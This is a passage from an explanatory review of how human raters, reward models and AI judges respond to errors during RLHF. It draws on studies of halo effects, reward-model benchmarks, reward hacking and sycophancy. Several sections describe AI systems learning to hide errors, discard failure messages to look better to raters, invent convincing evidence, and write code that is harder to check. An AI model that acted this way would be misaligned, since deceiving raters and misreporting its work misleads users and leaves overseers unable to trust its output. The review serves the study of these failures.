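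The rater's own knowledge probably matters too. Everyone in Sen and Lee's study learned that Drew had been wrong, and the only difference was who told them. But a rater comparing two answers often hasn't noticed any error. Suppose both answers give the paracetamol limit as 6 grams, but only one includes a caveat that the figure may be wrong. A rater who doesn't know the limit sees no other difference between them, and the caveat makes the safer answer look worse. A rater who knows that the limit is 4 grams would probably prefer the answer with the caveat.

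People in the studies also answered different questions. Sen and Lee's participants judged whether Drew was trustworthy after about 15 minutes of conversation. Arena visitors chose the better of two answers, usually without any history with either model. People may trust a chatbot more in future if it admits a mistake, but a preference label for a single answer won't capture that benefit.

These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies tested them directly. Researchers could do so by taking one wrong answer and randomly varying whether it expresses no doubt, expresses doubt about the wrong figure, or corrects it. They would tell half the raters the right figure before scoring. If raters' knowledge explains the conflicting results, the penalty for expressing doubt should shrink or reverse among the raters who were told.

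## Do reward models and AI judges react to errors as people do?

What a language model learns during RLHF depends on how the reward model reacts to errors. A reward model can differ from its raters by missing errors they would notice or by reacting to features they don't care about. The same is true of an AI judge that replaces raters.

### How can a reward model learn the signs of an error?

Suppose weaker language models make more factual errors and also write more clumsily. Careful raters reject their answers because of the factual errors. A reward model can predict those choices fairly well by giving clumsy answers low scores, without knowing any of the facts. It would then give a high score to a fluent answer with the 6-gram paracetamol limit, which those raters would reject.

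Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such shortcuts in Skywork, a collection of preference labels used to train many leading open reward models. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers. When only one answer used lists or similar formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts 65.5% to a gap of 0.64, so a reward model with no other information about two answers would score the formatted one 0.64 higher. In the invented example where 10% of raters caught the overdose, the wrong dose lowered an answer's score by only 0.2. The reward model can learn to reward lists themselves, though formatted answers may well be better on average, for instance because stronger models use more lists.

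### Vague, flattering and jargon-filled answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned to do this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. A vague answer might say that exercise "supports health" where a specific one explains how it lowers the risk of diabetes. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer back to normal, so that both versions in a pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork.

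The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was only about 15% for list formatting, because people also liked lists, but above 50% for vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature (correlation −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

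The way the researchers counted ties somewhat inflates the disagreement between people and reward models. People could call a pair a tie, which counted as a vote against the exaggerated version, whereas a reward model almost always scores one answer higher.

As judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did.

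None of these five features is an error, so the experiment doesn't show how reward models react to mistakes. Vagueness is the most closely related to error, because a vague claim is harder to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague claims less for that reason, which could be how the preference got into the training data.

They also tried to remove the shortcuts by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been overvaluing those last two features, so the extra training overcorrected.

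### Can a reward model detect one wrong fact?

RM-Bench, a test from 2024, measures whether a reward model scores a good answer above a subtly worse one. As *FastGuide* (2026) describes it, the worse answer makes a small but decisive error, gives unsafe advice or refuses needlessly. Each answer comes in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed formatted version, so the test can compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one.

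*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for 16 models from November 2026. The table shows some of these scores beside the same models' scores on the chat questions in RewardBench, an older and more general test. A model that guessed would score 50% on RM-Bench.

| Model | RewardBench chat | RM-Bench chat |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 98.0% | 59.9% |
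| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 96.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 96.1% | 67.2% |
| RightDiff-8B | 89.4% | 73.1% |

A reward model can therefore choose the better of two chat answers almost every time on one test and do little better than chance on another where the answers differ only slightly. RightDiff had the highest RM-Bench scores in the comparison, 73.1% for chat and 76.1% across chat, mathematics, coding and safety. It lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into those that matter and those that don't, such as length. It then writes criteria based on the ones that matter and picks a winner. The comparison leaves out some newer reward models, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, and its general-purpose AI judges date from 2024, so today's models could score higher.

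A low RM-Bench score could mean that the reward model missed the error, or that it detected the error but gave more weight to the polished style.

Planted errors may make such tests too easy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors with wrong answers that models produced on their own. Reward models were worse at telling the unprompted errors from correct answers. However, some of the test's labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined the 20 most suspicious questions from its factual section and found that about half were mislabelled. In one, a user asked for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer labelled correct objected that Venus is hot, while one labelled wrong described the imaginary planet. The error rate for the whole test should be lower, since the audit examined only the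 most suspicious questions.

The most controlled test is in Huang, He and colleagues' *Long-form RewardBench* (2026). They took long answers of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and made two copies of each. They inserted a false statement into one copy and a similar true statement at the same place in the other, then checked whether a model scored the copy with the true statement higher. They did the same with harmful and harmless statements.

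Both models' accuracy depended on where the error appeared. A Skywork reward model was more accurate when the error came near the end. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was more accurate when it came near the beginning or the end than in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as answers got longer. The reward model's accuracy depended less on length. A wrong dose could therefore reduce an answer's reward by different amounts depending on which paragraph contains it, although the harm to the user is the same. Huang and colleagues tested only these two models, both from 2024. They also inserted one error for every 1,000 tokens, so only the shortest answers contained just one.

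They also found that when GPT-4.1 saw a set of long answers together, usually four, it picked the best one 74.6% of the time. When it scored each answer separately, the best one ranked first only 53.1% of the time, because it often gave a better and a worse answer the same score. So if an AI judge's score doesn't change after someone plants an error, the scale may be too coarse to reflect it.

### Do AI judges show a halo effect?

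One could test this directly by planting one error in a response and checking whether an AI judge lowers its scores for qualities the error didn't affect. In the closest study, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 ways of altering a text, each aimed at one aspect of its quality, and had people check what the alterations did. They conclude that AI judges confuse different criteria. As with human raters, this confusion may come from misunderstanding a criterion rather than from a horn effect. Nobody seems to have run such a test on the AI judges of 2026 with a single small error in a chatbot's answer.

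Researchers have instead looked for residual halo, the correlation between scores that real differences in quality don't explain. The independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli measured it for 12 AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen in *LLM Judges as Raters*, published in August 2026. The judges scored 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 200 on each of five criteria. The other 1,400 were in English.

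The calculation starts with a model of how likely each score is:

log(P_k/P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that an essay gets score level k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the level below. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge and δ the difficulty of the criterion. ρ adjusts for which of the three scoring rounds the score came from, and τ_k for how hard it is to reach level k. Once fitted, the model gives an expected score for every essay, judge and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the expected spread.

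Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 on every criterion, but the judge gives it 160 for both grammar and argument, so both residuals are positive. Residual halo measures how much a judge's residuals for different criteria tend to be high or low together. It is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of criteria (ten pairs for five criteria).

On the Portuguese essays, the 12 judges' mean residual halo was 0.264. Individual judges ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli calculated the same measure for trained human raters on two sets of English essays and found values between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The AI judges seemed to show at least as much halo as people, but the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria.

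Sunkavalli therefore had the AI judges score the same English essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and fitted one model to both sets of scores.

| Residual halo on the same essays | AI judges, median | AI judges, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result. No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people, but he considers the question unresolved. He decided to run the second comparison only after seeing the results of the first, and acknowledges that he might not have run it if those results had been different.

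Adding 11 AI judges to the calculation raised the human raters' residual halo from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, even though the human scores hadn't changed. A likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores. With only human scores, an impression the raters share can become part of that estimate. With the AI judges included, their scores dominate the estimate, and anything the humans judged differently ends up in the humans' residuals. A residual halo of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other raters were included.

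Sunkavalli also asked for each criterion's score in a separate request, so the judge could not see its other scores. On 125 essays, this cut the median residual halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six. This comparison is more convincing than the one with people because both conditions used the same judges and essays. It suggests that about half of the measured halo came from scoring the criteria together, but it doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate.

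### Does a judge's verdict depend on the other criteria?

An AI judge can assess an answer against every criterion in a rubric at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the verdict on one criterion changes when others are presented with it. The researchers had three sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama 3.1 model judge the same answers, first on one criterion at a time and then on up to ten together.

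On medical conversations, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, reached the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, and 36% of the answers kept the same verdict on every criterion. The second figure follows from the first, because if about one verdict in nine changes and an answer has nine or ten criteria, roughly a third of answers should have no changes. Random variation can't explain the changes, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request.

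Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion. Its scores shifted by 0.20 points on average with two criteria and by 0.36 with eight. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations, only 20% of the answers kept all their scores.

A halo effect alone does not explain these shifts, because it would pull the scores for one answer closer together. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged the two separately. When it judged them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2.

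The researchers reduced the shifts by training each model to match its own separate verdicts. For the smallest Qwen model, the share of scientific answers with fully matching scores rose from 22% to 59%. But separate verdicts aren't necessarily better. Before this training, two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1's medical verdicts more often when they judged the criteria together (77.3% versus 72.9% for Qwen3-8B), while the other two agreed slightly less often. Seeing the whole rubric may sometimes help a judge understand a criterion.

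### Is it more accurate to judge one criterion at a time?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked both methods against human judgments, using newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gave 5,003 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other texts, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric.

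| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric (percentage points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same, leaving out learners' essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric request was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Judging one criterion at a time did not make the verdicts more accurate overall. Luna and Gemini were about 6 points more accurate on essays by learners of English when they judged the whole rubric at once. Without those essays, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Separate judging also cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

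The last row, which comes from about a tenth of the texts, shows that much of the difference between the methods arises because the judges give different verdicts even when the same request is repeated. Switching methods on those texts still changed more verdicts than repeating a request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. An experimenter who compares an AI judge's verdicts before and after planting an error should therefore also repeat the request without the error, to see how many verdicts change anyway.

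Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo, so their results don't contradict Sunkavalli's. Scores can become less correlated with each other without getting closer to people's scores. Separate judging would still help a developer find which part of an answer is weak, because scores that share a general impression don't show this well.

### Are AI judges harsher than people?

In the planted-error studies, AI judges were harsher than people about some mistakes and more lenient about others. On student essays, they were harsher much more consistently. All 11 AI judges that scored Sunkavalli's English essays gave lower scores than the trained raters, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average. The two human raters for each set differed from each other by about 1%. Harshness could also change from one version of a model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points out of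 1,000 lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One explanation is that AI judges penalize errors too heavily. Rao and Callison-Burch cite another 2026 study, by Mathew and colleagues, in which language models marked essays down for minor errors that people largely disregarded. If this were the main reason, AI judges should usually fall furthest below human raters on the weakest essays. Sunkavalli found that pattern in only one of the four English sets. In two others, the gap was largest on the best essays, and the fourth showed neither pattern.

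Rao and Callison-Burch also found that AI judges gave fewer high scores than people did, in this case to learners' essays. People put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, but none of the three AI judges put more than 4.2% there when judging one criterion at a time. The human raters may have known conventions for awarding a 4 or a 5 that the written criteria left out. Taking the median of the three judges' scores didn't help, because all three scored too low. The median was 12.8 percentage points less accurate than the best judge alone.

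## When do ratings reward fixing an error, and when hiding it?

A language model can earn a better rating by correcting an error, but also by making the error harder to notice or leaving out the passage that contains it. A small calculation can only illustrate how much each change raises the rating, because nobody has measured all of its quantities for the same raters and answers.

Suppose raters notice an error with probability p. Those who notice it take off a direct penalty d and a spillover penalty h, and the others take off nothing. The error then lowers the average rating by p(d + h). Suppose also that the reward model has learned these averages exactly. Compared with leaving the error as it is:

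- fixing it gains p(d + h)
- hiding it, by lowering the chance that raters notice from p to q, gains (p − q)(d + h)
- disclosing it costs (1 − p)(d + h), because raters who would have missed it now penalize it too, unless they give credit for candour
- leaving out the passage gains p(d + h) − v, where v is what the passage is worth to raters

A model can learn to hide errors without intending to. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. If some responses happen to state the wrong paracetamol limit in a more confident tone, and raters catch fewer errors in confident text, those responses will score higher and become more common.

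The table shows the change in rating points when d = 1. With spillover, h is also 1.

| | Noticed 80% of the time, with spillover | Without spillover | Noticed 10% of the time, with spillover | Without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the error | +1.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Make it half as noticeable | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| Disclose it | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Leave out a passage worth 1.2 points | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

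### Fixing and hiding

If raters notice the typo "headahce" 80% of the time and the 6-gram limit, which is an overdose, 10% of the time, fixing the typo raises the average rating eight times as much as fixing the limit. Training on such ratings will mostly remove the errors that raters can see.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a more general version of this. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. If an AI has limited effort to divide among many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them, the AI will put less than the ideal effort into the rest. For this to hold, the AI only has to behave as if it were maximizing its score. The effect is weaker when qualities improve together. For example, a model that learns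 to check facts because raters catch glaring mistakes may also get fewer doses wrong.

Spillover doubles the rating gain from both fixing and hiding an error, so it doesn't by itself make hiding the better choice. Fixing always raises the rating at least as much as hiding does. The difference is q(d + h), the loss that remains because some raters still notice the hidden error, and it is zero if nobody notices.

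Whether a model learns to fix errors or hide them may depend on which is easier. A typo is easier to correct than to disguise. To correct a wrong drug dose, however, the model has to know the right figure or look it up, and learning the limit for paracetamol won't help with ibuprofen. A confident tone, by contrast, could make errors harder to notice on every subject.

The size of the penalty matters less if raters compare two answers that differ only in the error. A rater who notices a typo will choose the clean copy whether the typo lowers the score by a quarter of a point or by two points. If the flawed answer is better in other ways, the rater will reject it only when the penalty outweighs those merits, so spillover can change the label.

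### Disclosing and leaving out

A model that doesn't know the right limit could still warn that its figure may be wrong. In the example, this warning lowers the rating by 1.8 points, because nine raters in ten would have missed the error. Half of that drop comes from spillover. Disclosing the typo lowers the rating by only 0.4 points, so the penalty is largest for the error that most needs a warning.

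Raters might penalize an error less when the AI admits it. But the wrong figure lowers the rating by only 0.2 points on average when the AI doesn't disclose it, so admitting the error improves the average rating only if raters deduct less than 0.2 points for it, a tenth of the usual penalty.

If a rater is certain to notice every error, admitting one does not lower the rating. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using arithmetic puzzles. A program checked every answer, and the reward did not depend on whether the model admitted failure. They trained a small Qwen model 20 times by the same procedure, starting from a version that already admitted many of its failures. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten of them admitted failure more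 often than the starting model and ten less often. Because admitting failure was neither rewarded nor penalised, small random differences during training seem to have determined how often each model did it.

The reward covered the whole response, so when the answer failed, the admission was penalized too. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting the admission from that penalty raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average.

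Leaving out a wrong passage never gains as much as fixing it, but it may be the best option for a model that can't fix it. Suppose raters value a correct paracetamol limit at 1.2 points, and the raters are pharmacists who notice a wrong limit 80% of the time. Compared with a correct limit, leaving the limit out loses 1.2 points. Without spillover, a wrong limit loses only 0.8 points on average, so it scores better than no limit. With spillover, it loses 1.6, so leaving it out gains 0.4. Better-informed raters therefore increase the reward for getting the dose right, but they can also increase the reward for not mentioning it.

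A model may also leave out correct figures, because it can't always tell which ones are wrong. If nine in ten of its dose limits were wrong, leaving them all out would still gain an average of 0.9 × 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.24 points, but would also remove the one in ten that were correct.

Automatic fact-checkers examine many more claims than a human rater could, but they have produced a similar result. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded for factual accuracy gave some facts that were less relevant to the question, and its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Rewarding detail as well improved both accuracy and detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model added true, general statements that were less relevant. Rewarding accuracy and relevance together raised the win rate to 54.4%.

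*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same problem in newer methods. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. One method's reward included a term for relevance, but the term's weight was too small, so the reward still rose with the number of such claims. These results show that models added safe claims, but only suggest that they also left out risky ones.

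### When one error already ruins the rating

So far, each error has lowered the rating by its own amount. Under a conjunctive rule, where an answer fails if it falls short on any criterion, the first error a rater notices may already lower the rating to the minimum. In that case, if an answer has two errors and raters are certain to notice both, fixing one doesn't raise the rating unless the other is fixed too.

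When raters may miss the errors, fixing one still gains something. Suppose an answer contains both the typo and the wrong dose, raters notice each independently, and noticing either costs F points. The average loss is

F × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82F

Correcting the dose reduces the loss to 0.80F, a gain of 0.02F. Without the typo, the same correction would gain 0.10F. A harmless typo can therefore remove four fifths of the reward for correcting a dangerous overdose, because most raters have already failed the answer for its spelling. A hidden error reduces the reward for fixing another error much less. If an answer has two errors and raters notice each one 10% of the time, fixing one gains 0.09F.

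A floor can also stop a model from learning. Some training algorithms sample a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all of them score at the floor, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

*KARL* (2026) describes how training can reward a model for withholding an answer. The rewards distinguish correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, such as "I don't know". Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, gives six wrong answers and abstains twice. If abstaining scores even slightly more than a wrong answer, both abstentions score above the group's average and become more likely. The algorithm also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one.

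With fixed rewards of this kind, the model abstained too much early in training and never recovered. Once it abstained in every response in a group, the scores were all the same and learning stopped.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a more general form of hiding in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the AI knows everything that happened, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the AI's work by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then trains the AI to maximize how good its work looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

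They define two kinds of mistake by the rater. The overestimation error is the amount by which the work looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way. They then define two failures, comparing the AI's behaviour with some reference behaviour:

- In deceptive inflation, the average overestimation error is higher and the AI's work looks better to the rater.
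- In overjustification, the average underestimation error is lower but the AI's work is actually worse.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever RLHF selects behaviour that isn't truly the best, provided the truly best behaviour doesn't also look best to the rater. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

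Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the gap between them grows. That gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so it can grow only if the overestimation error rises, the underestimation error falls, or both.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then decides whether to try installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The driver is worth 1 point to the user, a successful CUDA installation another 10, and a failed one −5. The assistant can run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −6, because the user dislikes the hiding as well as the failure.

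The rater sees only the log. If it reports the driver and nothing about CUDA, either the assistant never tried or it hid a failure. Let s be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (1 − 6) = 1 − 6s

An openly reported failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure scores 1 − 6s, where s is the rater's probability that the assistant hid a failure, so hiding scores higher whenever s is below 5/6. For example, a rater who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure still gives it −3.8, slightly more than the −4 it would get for reporting the failure.

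The table compares the assistant's options in two cases. The first number is an option's true average value, and the second is how valuable it looks to the rater.

| | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 / −2.0 | 1.0 / −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and report any failure | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any failure | 3.0 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

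In the first case, the assistant should try to install CUDA and report any failure, but hiding a failure looks best to the rater, which leads to deceptive inflation. In the second case, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But the suspicious rater would take a log with no CUDA output as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore favours overjustification, in which the assistant attempts the installation anyway to show that it has nothing to hide.

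More suspicious raters can stop an AI from hiding failures, but they can also lead it to do worse work in order to look honest. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant produces long logs that the user doesn't want, because a rater might otherwise doubt that an installation succeeded. A chatbot might similarly pad an answer with intermediate steps and references that the user doesn't need.

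Lang and colleagues also simulated the CUDA example with an artificial rater, and the AI switched between hiding and reporting at exactly the level of suspicion they had predicted. The simulation confirms their calculation but doesn't show that people form beliefs this way.

The result depends heavily on the rater's beliefs lagging behind the AI's behaviour. If the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaved, apparent and true value would be the same on average, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Developers can collect new ratings as a model changes, but Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that raters who never learn which answers were wrong may not become more suspicious.

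The wrong paracetamol limit is a slightly different case, because the rater can see the whole answer but doesn't know enough to judge it. The effect on the rating is much the same, since the answer looks better than it is.

### How far does training enlarge a bias?

A higher score for hiding an error doesn't show how common hiding will become. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this question for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks.

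Recall that RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that was common at the start can therefore remain more likely than a rarer one with a higher reward.

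Suppose a model at first states the wrong limit plainly in 90% of its answers, states it less noticeably in 9%, and gives the right limit in 1%. Suppose also that raters notice the plain error 10% of the time and the less noticeable one 2% of the time. With spillover, the less noticeable error scores 0.16 higher than the plain one, and the right answer scores 0.20 higher than the plain one.

| | Start | β = 0.05, no spillover | β = 0.05, with spillover | β = 0.01, with spillover |
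|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit, stated plainly | 90% | 63% | 25% | 0% |
| Wrong limit, less noticeable | 9% | 31% | 60% | 14% |
| Right limit | 1% | 5% | 15% | 86% |

At β = 0.05, spillover makes both the hidden error and the right answer more common, but most answers end up with the hidden error because it was more common in the starting model. With a much weaker penalty for moving away from that model, the right answer becomes the most common because it scores 0.04 higher, provided the reward model captures such a small gap accurately. If raters never noticed the hidden error, the gap would be zero, and the hidden error would remain nine times as common as the right answer however long training continued.

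Shapira and colleagues show that training makes a trait more common exactly when responses with the trait have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than responses without it, where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. When training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When it changes the model a lot, a few very high-scoring responses can dominate the average and reverse the direction of the change. The change also depends on how mixed the starting model's responses are. If the model always or never shows the trait, training can't change how common it is.

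Raters can prefer a trait in most comparisons without training making it more common. Suppose agreeing answers usually win 60% of comparisons with answers that correct the user, but a tenth of them are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual ones score 0.41 above the corrections and the bad ones 4.60 below, so the average gap is

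0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

Gentle training would therefore make agreement slightly less common. Confidently wrong answers could score lower on average for the same reason if nearly every rater rejected the worst ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with the user higher than correcting them. They took questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correction scored higher on most.

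They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Training on biased ratings can therefore improve a model on some questions while the bias makes it worse on others.

Training can reinforce only the responses it samples, whereas the formula assumes it can find every response, however rare. In coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding a model for reporting its failures could make it do so more often if it still sometimes reported them, but not once such reports had disappeared from its samples. The same applies to fixing errors. If a model never gives the correct 4-gram limit during training, training on the ratings can't reinforce that answer, but it can still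 reinforce stating the wrong limit less noticeably or leaving the limit out.

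## Have models trained on ratings been shown to hide errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to hide errors by comparing how often people caught a model's wrong answers from before and after training. It used two models of about 7 billion parameters each, and people caught far fewer of the wrong answers given after training. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the way the models were trained.

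### Wrong answers that more people accepted

One of the models, based on Meta's Llama 2, answered questions about long passages of text. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other model, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. Each puzzle had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

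Wen and colleagues ran RLHF on the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and once with a reward model trained on Arena votes on ordinary chatbot conversations. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

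People then judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted their output more often.

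| | Reading, reward from judgments of similar answers | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in output accepted (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong output that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The 58.5% error rate is worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. Because the model was right about half the time, the rate also means that readers accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

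A few gullible raters are unlikely to explain the changes, since between 71% and 76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after RLHF. The programming result is the least certain, because with so few raters, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in 20. Raters didn't become lazier either, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

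Raters had only three minutes for this task, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The results therefore apply to raters in a hurry, as many raters of AI responses are.

### Did the model hide its errors or fix the obvious ones?

The programmers often began by scanning for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list and crashes. Wen and colleagues observed that the trained model made fewer of these mistakes, although its programs were still wrong. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that show what each part of a program does. In one example, only the trained model's program fooled people,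 although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

The detection rate can fall even if no error becomes harder to see, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model learned to hide errors. Suppose 100 answers contain 40 visible errors, which raters notice 80% of the time, and 20 hidden ones, which they notice 10% of the time. Raters catch 34 of the 60 errors, or 57%. If training removes 30 of the visible errors and changes nothing else, raters catch 10 of the remaining 30, or 33%. The detection rate falls by about 23 points, roughly as much as in the reading experiments, but the answers contain half as many errors.

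Something similar probably explains part of the programming result. The reward penalized programs that failed simple tests, so training removed the bugs that simple tests reveal and left many others. A program with any remaining bug counted as wrong, so raters accepted more wrong programs. The code also became less readable, which is better evidence of hiding because it makes the remaining bugs harder to find.

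The reading experiments separate the two explanations better. To calculate how often people accepted wrong answers, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. People must therefore have accepted it more often after RLHF because of the argument that came with it.

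Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and then switched to the other, or invented evidence that had little to do with its answer. Afterwards, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Removing a contradiction improves a response, but here it also removed a clue that the answer was wrong. A model can therefore make a serious error harder to notice just by fixing the visible errors around it.

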